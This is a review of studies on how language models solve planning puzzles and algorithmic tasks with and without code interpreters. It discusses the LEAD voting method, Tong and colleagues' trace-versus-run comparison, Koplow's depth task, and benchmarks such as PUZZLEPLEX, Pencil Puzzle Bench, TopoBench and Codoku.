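Pushkin and Abbé found such moves in Checker Jumping. They made one call per move, as in MAKER, and gave the model a rule for recognizing safe moves. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini got each step wrong in at most two of 25 samples. On Checker Jumping, it got most moves right almost every time, but with 12 or more checkers per colour it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Different models had trouble with different moves, so these moves are not simply the hardest in the puzzle.

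The mistakes were mostly in updating the board. When a red checker joined a long row of red ones, o4-mini often left one out and returned a board that was too short. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol. In Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's errors came mainly from choosing the wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé suggested numbering the checkers too but did not test this.

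Their own remedy, called LEAD, lets the model look ahead when it is unsure:

1. The software asks for the next move and board several times, usually as many times as there are checkers per colour. If all the answers agree, it accepts them.
2. If they disagree, it asks for the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
3. It discards any eight-move answer from the earlier position that doesn't begin with the move already accepted, and asks again.
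4. Each remaining answer counts as one vote for the current move. The software repeats this until one candidate leads by three.

Looking ahead can help the model detect a bad board, because the board leads to nonsense a few moves later. Starting one move earlier helps because a model may handle a difficult move better in the middle of an answer than at the beginning. With 15 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when the answer started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

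The success rates below are percentages, from 50 runs each:

| Model | Checkers per colour | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
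| Qwen3 Thinking | 14 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 15 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 16 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle at 14 and 16 checkers but rarely or never at 13, 15 and 17. A single move that the model consistently gets wrong could produce this pattern, but a steady error rate per move could not, because larger puzzles have more moves and would fail more often.

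Both parts of LEAD matter. At 13 checkers, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 28% without the look-ahead, and to zero without the votes from the earlier position. At the largest sizes, 17 checkers for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen3, the first-round answers too often shared the same mistake, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of votes in that round to 70.

Token use is high for such short solutions. For 13 checkers, which take 195 moves, o4-mini used about 460,000 tokens with one call per move, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with LEAD. For 17 checkers, which take 323 moves, GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million. Most of that effort goes into getting the model to copy a row of checkers correctly. An environment like Su and colleagues' could update the board itself with only a line or two of code.

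## Experiments that separate running code from writing it

When a model gets an interpreter, it writes its method as a program, a machine runs the program without slips, and in an agent loop the model gets the result back and can try again. Any of these changes could explain why writing programs works so well on Tower of Hanoi. A program may be easier to reason in than prose, in which case the interpreter would hardly matter.

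### The same program, traced and run

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning*, using 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting, shortest paths and the travelling salesman problem. Each model attempted every problem once in prose, with code forbidden, and once by writing a Python program and working out its output without running it. The researchers then ran the program. Tracing the program by reasoning alone is a form of think-and-execute, with real code in place of pseudocode.

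Six models tried 1,113 problems, three times each:

| Way of working | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in prose | 17.21% |
| Program, traced by the model | 17.37% |
| Same program, run in Python | 48.84% |

Running the code nearly tripled the score, but writing it without running it added almost nothing. The 95% interval for the difference between prose and traced code was −0.30 to +0.61 percentage points.

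Tong and colleagues split this gain into two parts. Python does better when the program is right and the model traces it wrongly. The model does better when the program is wrong or crashes and it finds the right answer anyway. The difference between the two shares is the gain from running the code:

$$\underbrace{33.08\%}_{\text{program right, tracing wrong}} - \underbrace{1.61\%}_{\text{program wrong, tracing right}} = 31.47\%.$$

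Since 48.84% of the programs were correct, the models gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time when the program was correct. When the program was wrong, they reached the right answer only about 3% of the time.

The gain was largest on the NP-hard tasks, at 53 points. The test problems in those tasks were evidently small enough for an ordinary program to solve. Ten of the 40 tasks scored zero under all three conditions. Some of these involve sorting, which Python can do in one line, so the zeros are more likely due to the answer format or the grading than to the models' limits.

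Of the programs that failed when Python ran them, 70% finished and gave a wrong answer, 21% crashed or contained a syntax error, and 9% ran out of time. Search limits were a minor problem on these tasks compared with programs that computed the wrong thing. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception, as 32% of its failures were timeouts.

The six models were mostly small or old, and several do not think at length, so the result may not carry over to strong LRMs. Tong and colleagues also gave 350 problems to two stronger models. GPT-5.4 scored 43% in prose, 41% when it traced its programs and 54% when Python ran them, a much smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53%, 73% and 78%, which would mean that most of its gain came from writing code rather than running it. But these percentages apparently leave out answers that the software couldn't read, and for Opus that was more than half of the traced and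 executed ones. If those answers are counted as wrong, its scores become 50%, 33% and 31%, and prose scores highest. The Opus figures are too incomplete to support either conclusion. For GPT-5.4, running the code adds 9 to 13 points, depending on how the unreadable answers are counted.

The paper also includes a proof that code is never a worse medium than prose, but the proof assumes most of its conclusion by treating prose as the same useful information as code plus irrelevant variation in wording. In a more informative accompanying experiment, Tong and colleagues had models translate their programs back into prose and then answer from the translation. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% with no reasoning to read, 52% with the translation and 56.5% with its own original prose. Across the models, the difference between translated and original prose was not statistically significant, but Haiku scored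 lower with the translation in every variant they tried. The original prose may contain a little information that the code leaves out.

### A task with adjustable depth

Tong and colleagues' tasks differ from one another in many ways besides length. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a task in which the amount of work grows while the method stays the same. The solver recovers a hidden formula one term at a time. This is not a planning puzzle, because the solver has no moves to choose and no goal position to reach.

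Each term has a switch and a few numbered bits, and it is active when its switch is on and all its bits are 1. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of terms are active and 0 otherwise. The model receives the terms found so far and some worked examples of the formula, and must name the bits in the next term.

A small version has five bits, and each term uses two of them. Term 1 uses bits 1 and 3, and term 2 uses bits 2 and 4. Term 3 is unknown, and its switch is on in every example.

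| Example | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Bits equal to 1 | Output | Active known terms | Term 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on | off | 1, 3, 5 | 0 | Term 1 | Active |
| B | on | on | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | None | Active |
| C | off | on | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | Term 2 | Inactive |

In example A, term 1 is active but the output is 0, so term 3 must also be active to make the number of active terms even. In B, only term 3 can explain the output of 1. The bits of term 3 must therefore be 1 in both A and B, and only bits 3 and 5 are. A solver that ignored the known terms would compare B and C, the examples with output 1, and find only bit 4 in common.

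The real test has 12 bits, three bits per term and 32 examples. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right less than half a percent of the time. With 255 known terms, about half the switches are on in a typical example, and the model has to check roughly 4,000 terms before it can work out the next one. Each check is trivial, and a short program can do them all and then try all 220 candidates.

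Koplow and colleagues call this out-of-distribution reasoning, meaning reasoning about problems unlike those in the training data, because the formulas are random. They call the number of known terms "depth", but "length" might be a better word, since the model can check each known term independently of the others. Every trial also supplies the correct earlier terms, so a mistake in one step cannot cause an error in the next. The task is still a good test of long, exact bookkeeping. In simulations, solvers that lacked some of the known terms or the examples failed once there were 31 or more known terms.

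OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both at high reasoning effort, gave these numbers of correct answers:

| Known terms | Sol, no tool | Sol, with code | Opus, no tool | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's runs with code at 255 terms ended in server errors. Even if they count as failures, Sol's success rate is 88%.

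Both models could find the method without help, as their results with 15 terms show, but somewhere between 15 and 127 terms they stopped being able to apply it. It isn't clear from the scores alone whether they lost count or skipped the calculation because of its length and guessed, as some models did on Tower of Hanoi in the tests by Igbinedion and colleagues. Either way, accuracy still collapses on a long enough calculation in models far newer than those in the Apple study, and an interpreter prevents this over the whole range that Koplow and colleagues tested.

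### A working program that cannot run

These results don't show whether the model benefited from running the program or just from writing it. Koplow and colleagues tested this with two small Qwen3 thinking models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They first let each model run code to solve a step with 31 known terms. Then they kept the whole conversation, including the working program and its output, told the model it could no longer run code, and gave it new examples for the next step. The model could revise its answer up to three times.

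In 500 trials per model, the larger model was right 0.4% of the time and the smaller one 0.2%, falling to zero after the revisions. Random guessing would do about as well. Seeing a correct program did not help these models when they had to execute it themselves, much as the recursive algorithm did not help the models in the Apple study.

The revisions were a weak form of feedback because they gave the model no new information, such as what had gone wrong. The experiment therefore shows that rereading and thinking again don't explain the gain from tools, but it doesn't show what a model might do with a useful error message and no interpreter. Larger models might also manage 32 terms by hand, since Sol made no mistakes with 15.

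When the code could run, seeing the result helped the smaller model more than the 30-billion-parameter model. With 127 known terms, the larger model often needed only one run. The smaller model's first program was often wrong, and its accuracy rose as Koplow and colleagues allowed it more rounds of running and repairing its code. The non-thinking versions also gained from the tool, but they still did worse as the number of terms grew.

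Tool use added little text. At 31 terms, each model's total token use stayed within about 35% of its total without the tool. The larger models often used fewer tokens with the tool, since a short program replaced a long calculation in prose.

### Testing a plan before answering

A model can also use an interpreter to find out that its plan is wrong, as in the River Crossing transcripts that Khan and colleagues published in June 2025. For the small puzzles, GPT-4o and o4-mini usually wrote breadth-first searches. These need no separate check, because a correct search considers only safe crossings and stops at the goal.

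With 20 pairs, though, o4-mini had to simulate its crossing pattern to find out that it failed, and it also tested the replacement before answering. GPT-4o submitted its own faulty pattern untested, and Khan and colleagues found the mistake only when they ran the moves through their own simulator.

The check that GPT-4o left out is easy to write. It replays the crossings and applies the safety rule after each one. GPT-4o must already have coded that rule for its searches on the smaller puzzles, so it had the tool and most of the program it needed but didn't use them for this check. Such a check also depends on the model interpreting the rules correctly. If o4-mini had misinterpreted the safety rule, its simulation might have accepted a bad plan.

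Khan and colleagues call merely carrying out a plan "first-order agency" and being able to judge and revise it "second-order agency", and they compare the two with fast and slow thinking in people. These terms fairly describe the two transcripts, but there is very little evidence for them as a finding about the models. One success in one attempt is compatible with any true success rate above 2.5%, and one failure with any rate below 97.5%. If both models solved the puzzle half the time, this split would appear in one comparison out of four.

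More transcripts would give better estimates of the success rates but would not explain them, because GPT-4o and o4-mini differ in more than whether they think at length. A more informative experiment would stop o4-mini from running its simulation and measure how often it submits the faulty plan. Even one success shows that such puzzles are not impossible for a language model with an interpreter, and o4-mini with Python solved a crossing for 20 pairs.

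### When a computation is not enough

A list of moves needs no explanation, since a grader can replay it. In competition mathematics, the solver usually has to show why an answer is right, and access to an interpreter can lead a model to skip the argument. *From Proof to Program* calls this habit of narrowing a solution to whatever code can compute "tool-induced myopia". The study uses 1,679 problems that a language model judged Python would help with but not fully solve. Seven models tried 1,000 of them with and without an interpreter.

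Average accuracy rose from 37.6% to 43.3% with the tool. To compare the reasoning, the researchers used only problems with a correct final answer and had GPT-5 judge which of a model's two solutions was better argued. They also measured how many steps of a reference solution were missing, and had another model score the individual steps.

| Average over seven models | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
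| Correct final answers | 37.6% | 43.3% |
| Solution preferred by GPT-5 | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Reference steps missing | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Score for individual steps | 76.7% | 71.1% |

All three measures of reasoning got slightly worse on average, but the judge, GPT-5, did not find worse arguments from the two models that gained the most accuracy from the tool. It preferred the solutions written with code for both o4-mini, which gained 19.3 points, and Claude Opus 4, which gained 12.5. For Opus, the preference was 58.6% to 41.3%. GPT-5 was also one of the seven models tested, which is another reason for caution about its judgments.

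The evidence is stronger among solutions that relied heavily on the tool. As the number of tool calls rose, GPT-5 increasingly preferred the version without code. Logical errors and unsupported assumptions became more common in all or nearly all models, while algebra mistakes became rarer in about half of them. The researchers also read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model, 70 in total, and found that 54% used computation in place of a necessary derivation. Because they read only suspicious solutions, this figure is a poor estimate of how common the problem is overall.

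Models also seem able to lose this habit. Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code output only as a hint raised the share of its tool-assisted solutions that the judge preferred from 45.6% to 52.7%, although accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training on pairs of well-argued and tool-dependent solutions raised the share to 58.2% and accuracy to 27.6%.

The same weakness could matter for planning puzzles whenever the answer is more than a list of moves, such as a claim that no solution exists. An exhaustive search can prove that six pairs cannot cross in a three-person boat. A program that tries a million random crossings without finding a solution does not prove this, though its output may look just as convincing.

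### Rescued or replaced

People who agreed about the results of the Apple study have disagreed sharply about what the interpreter contributes when a model writes the Hanoi program and Python prints a million correct moves. The interpreter could be sparing a capable reasoner some clerical work, or it could be doing the part that the model is unable to do.

Lawrence Chan took the favourable view in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a reply to the study. Chan wrote that perhaps a language model can't do generalized reasoning in the Apple researchers' sense, but "an LLM with a simple code interpreter definitely can" (quoted in The Decoder). Chatbots such as ChatGPT come with an interpreter, and Chan sees no reason to judge the model without the rest of the system. Khan and colleagues add that banning code forces a problem solver to act as a "human simulator" that copies out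 thousands of steps. On this view, the intelligent part of the work is choosing a method, stating it precisely enough for a machine, and noticing when it fails, while writing out the moves tests something no sensible engineer would do by hand.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus accepted that models can solve some of the puzzles with code, but argued that this supports neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has long advocated this approach. He argues that the symbolic part deserves a good share of the credit, because code is symbolic and the models can't reliably solve the puzzles without it. He also suspects that a model may simply retrieve the Hanoi program from its training data, which would help less with a new problem or in an environment that keeps changing.

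Shojaee and colleagues answered the question about code in an appendix to the later version of their study. They argue that tools make AI systems more helpful and raise their scores but do not improve their reasoning. They use the calculus exam comparison, which Marcus had already used, and John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and people outside the room think the answers come from a fluent speaker. A model might likewise use tools well without understanding the problem. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, had made a similar point to Marcus, writing that the test was "not just about 'solving' the puzzle" in a message quoted in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM.

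The Chinese room argument fits poorly with their position, however. The person in the room follows the rules perfectly and still understands nothing, yet the Apple test treats a failure to follow rules perfectly as evidence against a model's reasoning. If flawless execution doesn't prove understanding, a mistake on move 40 is only weak evidence that understanding is absent. And when a model writes a program, the model supplies the rules and the interpreter follows them. Marcus's objection is stronger because it concerns whether the model worked out those rules or remembered them.

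The experiments favour Marcus's view of the division of labour between model and interpreter. The interpreter supplies an ability the models lack, and writing or seeing a program does not make up for it. Opus 4.8 answered none of 100 questions correctly by hand at 255 terms. It failed at the computation itself, so the interpreter is more than a convenience.

Koplow and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that models can write programs they haven't memorized. Both large models wrote working programs almost every time, even though the task isn't a textbook exercise. The formulas are random, so the models can't have recalled the answers, and they probably hadn't seen the exact program either. But counting active terms and trying 220 candidates are routine programming, and the prompt explains how the formula works. This is better evidence than a Hanoi program, though a planning problem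 that needs an unfamiliar method would be a harder test.

*From Proof to Program* has the clearest case of literal replacement, in which a numerical search for a minimum replaced a derivation that the model could do by itself.

Chan and Marcus expect the same scores, so comparing scores cannot settle whether to credit the model or the whole system. They disagree about what to call the result and, to some extent, about how far it will generalize. Marcus wrote in 2025 that hybrids of networks and code were not yet reliable or general enough. He later warned in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the approach is not a cure-all, and asked for a system that can work out for itself what each occasion needs.

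That part of the dispute could be tested, starting with a version of Tower of Hanoi that forbids moves directly between the first and third pegs. The usual recursive program breaks this rule within two moves. A correct program is just as easy to run and only slightly longer. It moves the smaller disks to the third peg, the largest disk to the middle peg, the smaller disks back to the first peg, the largest disk to the third peg, and the smaller disks on top of it. This takes $3^N - 1$ moves for N disks. A model that has only memorized the standard program will fail even with three disks, while one that can adapt the method should solve the puzzle at any size for which the program has time to print the moves.

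## Benchmarks that test many kinds of puzzle with and without code

The four Apple puzzles are well known and a short program solves each of them, so they can't show how much code helps when the rules are unfamiliar or no short method exists. Since October 2025, researchers have published wider test sets that together cover dozens of puzzles. In some of these sets, the model writes a program, while in others software only checks the model's moves. In the most recent one, the model has a command line, an interpreter and ready-made solvers.

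### Programs written in one attempt

In *PUZZLEPLEX*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 15 puzzles for which they knew of no published strategies. Models either played a puzzle themselves or wrote a program to play it. Each model wrote 32 programs per puzzle and could not run or revise any of them.

Three of the puzzles, like the Apple ones, have a single player and no element of chance. In TidyTower, the player turns the cubes in a stack until they all show the same colour at the front. In OptimalTouring, the player plans a day of sightseeing to maximize the total value of the sites visited, given their locations, opening hours and visiting times. In CountMaximalCocktails, the player gets a list of drugs and the pairs that interact badly, and must find every safe combination that would become unsafe if any other drug were added. If there are four drugs and only 1 and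 2 interact badly, those combinations are {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}.

Scores run from 0 to 1. These are the averages over the three puzzles at the easier of two levels, for seven of the models:

| Model | Playing | Average program | Best of 32 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
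| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The researchers' own programs averaged 0.89, so code can do well on these puzzles. But the stronger models did worse on average when they wrote programs than when they played the puzzles themselves, the opposite of the result on Tower of Hanoi.

Three puzzles are too few to support much of a conclusion. DeepSeek-R1's 0.64 is the average of 0.00 on TidyTower, 0.91 on OptimalTouring and 1.00 on CountMaximalCocktails. Its 95% interval is 0.64 ± 1.38, which is wider than the scale. Long and colleagues report per-puzzle scores only for playing, so the averages don't show which of the three puzzles suits code.

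The low scores on TidyTower may also reflect problems with the prompts more than the difficulty of the puzzle. Almost every model scored zero, but in a separate test GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved nearly every instance once the researchers removed earlier inputs and outputs from the prompt. The paper's statistics list TidyTower as taking a single turn, so there should have been no history to remove. The published rules also contradict their worked example about which cubes turn when the player holds one still.

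The two-player games give better evidence that the programs were poor. At the easier level, DeepSeek-R1 won 56% of games against the researchers' hand-written opponents when it played directly, but only 31% when its programs played for it. In four of the five text games, the easier opponent moved at random.

Many of the programs did not play properly. Across all the puzzles, 16% of DeepSeek-R1's programs contained syntax errors, 11% crashed and 18% did not have the required form. More than half of QwQ-32B's programs had syntax errors. Timeouts ended at most 3% of any model's runs, so slow searches were a minor problem. The models could not see the syntax errors and crashes, which an interpreter would have exposed at once.

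The best of 32 programs is therefore a better guide to what code could achieve, provided someone can identify it. That is easy when the answer is a sightseeing tour, whose value a few lines of code can add up, but harder when it is a count of drug combinations, which takes another correct program to check. At the harder level, the best program beat playing for eight of the 11 models. Programs were also far cheaper. For the models that the researchers paid to use, all the playing cost $903 and all the programs cost $65, and a good program can solve new instances for almost nothing.

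### Choosing between text and code

Most test sets fix in advance whether a model may write code, but in practice a model with an interpreter has to decide when to use it. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to make that choice on 144 tasks from three existing collections. The tasks include Blocks World, Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban, as well as arithmetic, spotting sarcasm and recommending films.

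The researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate 6,500 correct solutions by GPT-4o, many of which alternated between reasoning and Python. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. On each problem, a model could run up to eight scripts of up to 60 seconds each and read the output before continuing.

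Plain reinforcement learning worked badly on such a mixed set. The method compares several answers to the same problem, so it learns little when all of them are right or all are wrong. Chen and colleagues estimated each problem's value for training from the share *p* of 20 trial answers that were correct:

$$\Pi = 4p(1-p).$$

A problem the model solved 10 times out of 20 scores 1, and one it solved twice scores 0.36. When reinforcement learning started with the high-scoring problems, the 14-billion-parameter model gained 12.3 points instead of 3.5.

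The final test used 37 tasks that were not in the training set. The figures below are percentages of correct answers:

| Model and condition | SymBench (7 tasks) | Reasoning Gym (23) | BIG-Bench Hard (7) | All 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, text only | 22.3 | 39.6 | 80.4 | 44.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, must answer with code | 53.1 | 35.7 | 78.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, may use code | 33.7 | 39.7 | 70.4 | 44.4 |
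| Qwen 2.5 14B, trained | 65.6 | 70.1 | 86.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 43.1 | 54.6 | 87.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o with code interpreter | 63.9 | 68.4 | 85.9 | 70.9 |

Allowing the untrained Qwen models to use code added 0.3 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, 5.9 for the 7-billion one and 1.8 for the smallest. Training then added 28.0, 28.5 and 37.9 points, respectively.

GPT-4o's results show most clearly which tasks benefit from code, because the model did not go through this training. Code raised its score by 21 points on SymBench, which consists mainly of puzzles and exact symbol manipulation, and by 14 on Reasoning Gym, a broad mixture of arithmetic, logic, games and planning. It lowered the score by one point on BIG-Bench Hard, where many tasks depend on understanding language. A script can place eight queens on a chessboard, for example, but is little help in deciding which of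 two sentences is sarcastic. GPT-4o's results on the 107 training tasks follow the same pattern.

The paper doesn't report scores for individual tasks, so readers can't tell from a collection's average whether code failed on some of its puzzles. Scores on some tasks stayed at or near zero even after training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to limits in the underlying models, but they don't say which tasks were affected.

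Part of the 28-point gain probably didn't come from the interpreter, since training on thousands of worked solutions can improve a model's reasoning in general. To check this, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of solutions written only as text or only as a single program. Both versions improved less than the one that could alternate between text and code. Better reasoning in prose also helps a lot, since the newer Qwen3 14B scored 62.4% using text alone, without any of this training.

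One published solution shows how alternating can help. The puzzle is a Blocks World with nine blocks in three stacks and about 20 million possible arrangements. The trained model first wrote a depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it goes before trying another. The search timed out after 60 seconds. The model then switched to A*, which first explores positions that look closer to the goal, and found a plan. It wrote a third script to replay the moves and submitted them only after they passed this check. The feedback let the model replace a search that was too slow, which it could not have done with a single program.

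After reinforcement learning, the models checked their answers with code much more often, although nobody had told them to. Stronger models do not always use the result of their code. In one example from the paper, GPT-5 wrote code that produced the right answer but then relied on its own faulty reasoning.

### Feedback on moves without an interpreter

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested how feedback affects a model's performance when it has no code interpreter. The test set contains 300 grid puzzles of 20 varieties, including Sudoku. Depending on the variety, the solver fills or shades cells, divides up the grid or draws a loop. Every puzzle has exactly one solution.

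In the one-shot condition, each of 51 models had to return the complete list of mouse clicks needed to solve the puzzle. In the interactive condition, 48 of them could make moves, see the new board, check whether it broke any rules, and start again. The checker reports which rule was broken, for example that two shaded cells touch. The models could not write or run code, so this condition, which Waugh calls agentic, is closer to the move-by-move interface than to an agent loop as defined earlier. The median run took 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the longest took 1,221 turns.

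Waugh describes the gain as ranging from 4.8 percentage points for models that reason at length to 30.0 for models that don't. Both figures come from Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking on and off. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort gained even more:

| Model | Puzzles tried both ways | One-shot | Interactive | Interactive runs lost to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | 30 | 0% | 30.0% | 20 |
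| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking on | 84 | 28.6% | 33.3% | 33 |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 84 | 20.2% | 56.0% | 29 |

The errors in the last column are timeouts and other failed requests, which Waugh counts as unsolved puzzles. They make the gains hard to compare. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 28 of the 51 puzzles on which its interactive run finished, or 55%. That figure is probably too high, because longer runs on harder puzzles are more likely to fail. But the 4.8-point gain probably understates the effect of the feedback. The one-shot scores have the same problem, since GPT-5.2 lost 132 of its 300 one-shot attempts to errors.

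The puzzles differ as well. The 30 that Opus tried with thinking off came from only four varieties, whereas the 84 covered all 20.

How much work each condition allowed may explain much of the rest. With thinking off, a one-shot answer from Opus cost about five cents and an interactive run about $11, over 200 times as much. With thinking on, the cost roughly doubled, from $3.18 to $6.24. The interactive version gives a non-thinking model room to reason as well as feedback, but a thinking model already has that room. The checker therefore can't account for all of the 30-point gain.

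Feedback alone is not enough, either. GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off solved none of its 30 interactive puzzles, although no run ended in an error. Of the 48 models, 21 solved nothing in the interactive condition. Feedback that two shaded cells touch identifies a mistake, but the model still has to work out which cell to change and what follows from that change.

About half the 300 puzzles remained unsolved by any model in either condition. A SAT solver, a program that looks for a combination of true and false values that meets a list of conditions, solved all 62,231 puzzles from which Waugh chose the 300. The models in this test could not call such a solver. Many pencil puzzles are NP-complete in general, but these are not hard for a computer because the typical one has only about 100 cells.

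The results also cast doubt on the idea that models succeed because a puzzle is familiar. The best model solved all 15 puzzles of norinori, a little-known type where the player shades pairs of neighbouring cells, two cells per region. No model solved more than five of the 15 Sudokus, though Sudoku must be by far the most common of these puzzles in training data. The best model solved one puzzle of heyawake, which has rules about long lines and the connection of the whole grid.

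Waugh looked for other predictors of difficulty. The number of moves in the solution explained about 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle, while how far standard compression software could shrink the list of moves explained about 39%. Waugh interprets this to mean that repetitive solutions are easier, which would fit the long but regular River Crossing solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out. But Waugh defines the compression ratio as compressed size divided by original size and then describes a high ratio as a sign of repetition, when under that definition it would be a sign of less repetition. It is therefore unclear whether repetitive solutions were easier or harder.

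### When the model has to read a grid

A checker can only comment on a board that the model has understood. Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026), in *TopoBench*, examined that step with 900 puzzles from six families. Each depends on a property of the whole layout, such as whether everything connects. The researchers drew the grids in plain text and banned code, because they wanted to measure spatial reasoning. The best of the nine models, GPT-5 Mini at high effort, solved these percentages of 50 puzzles at each level:

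| Puzzle | Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undead | Place monsters to match what can be seen through mirrors | 88 | 80 | 52 |
| Bridges | Join numbered islands into one network | 90 | 72 | 44 |
| Pattern | Fill cells to match the lengths given for each row and column | 92 | 90 | 44 |
| Flow Free | Join matching dots without crossing paths | 66 | 22 | 2 |
| Galaxies | Divide the grid into rotationally symmetric regions | 58 | 0 | 0 |
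| Loopy | Draw one closed loop that fits the numbers | 32 | 0 | 0 |

No model solved any Galaxies or Loopy puzzle above the easy level. Even the hard boards are small, mostly 10 × 10. Maniparambil and colleagues point out that both puzzles require a property of the entire grid that a solver can't confirm one part at a time. In Loopy, two separate loops can satisfy every number, and a solver can find the mistake only by checking the whole board.

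The researchers had software track the position and answer questions about it, to find out whether the models had trouble reading the board or reasoning about it. Accuracy fell when the model could ask for a fresh drawing of the current grid, but rose when it could ask for a structured summary. The gain on the hard Bridges puzzles was 10%. In Bridges, the number on an island is how many bridges it needs, and the summary listed how many each island still lacked and which islands were already connected.

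A drawing contains the same information, but the model has to extract it. Text reaches the model as one long sequence, in which a cell is far from the cell directly below it. The researchers also found that accuracy rose for most of the puzzle families when they rewrote the grids so that every row had the same number of tokens, which supports the idea that vertical alignment was part of the problem.

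Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with extracting the constraints from the grid, not with reasoning about them. The summaries are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because working out which islands are connected is itself a step in solving the puzzle, so the software did some of the reasoning as well as extracting constraints. If the summaries raised GPT-5 Mini's score by 10 percentage points, it would still fail on nearly half the hard Bridges puzzles.

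Another of their experiments suggests that a rule checker could help. They inserted typical mistakes into partly completed correct solutions and let the models continue. Committing too early to a wrong path and making a move that broke a rule each lowered accuracy on Bridges and Undead by about 11 points. Broken rules appeared in only 2–7% of the models' own chains of thought. Repeating the same reasoning was much more common but did no measurable harm.

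Once a program had the grid in memory as a table of cells, it would avoid the reading and the rule-breaking. TopoBench does not test this, though the researchers used existing solver programs to analyse the puzzles. Its low scores are evidence about models without code, so they don't show that there is a kind of puzzle code can't solve.

### Puzzles that remain hard with every tool

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Codoku*, set out to build puzzles that running code would not give away. A codoku, short for "code sudoku", is a small Python program with some of its symbols missing. This is a simplified copy of their toy example:

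```
def codoku(a, b):
    c = -CONST
    if (ID OP ID) == -10:
        ID += CONST
    else:
        ID += CONST
    return a + 2 * b + c
```

The solver must replace each ID with a variable, OP with an operator, and each CONST with a number. The number 500 must appear once and 0 twice. When *a* is 10 and *b* is 20, the program has to take the first branch and return 1050.

Before any change, *a* + 2*b* is 50, so the changes must add exactly 1,000. Adding 500 to *b* does this, because *b* counts twice. That uses up the 500, so the other two constants are 0 and *c* is 0. The condition must equal −10, so it must be *c* − *a* or *a* − *b*. The second branch never runs, so any of the three variables can go there. The puzzle has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six are valid.

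A computer could try all 16,200 fillings, but the puzzles in the real test have far too many for that. The small ones average 39 lines and 59 blanks, which allow about $10^{72}$ fillings. The large ones average 133 lines and 366 blanks, which allow about $10^{540}$. Li and colleagues generate every puzzle from scratch by hiding parts of a working program, so each has a solution that the models can't have seen.

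They gave 100 puzzles of each size to five models that were current in September 2026. Each worked as a coding agent with a command line, an interpreter, constraint solvers, and the program that checks solutions. An attempt ended after one hour, $15 or 128 requests to the model. The percentages solved were:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77 | 62 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67 | 53 | 54 |
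| GLM 5.3 | 50 | 22 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | 28 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 29 | 22 |

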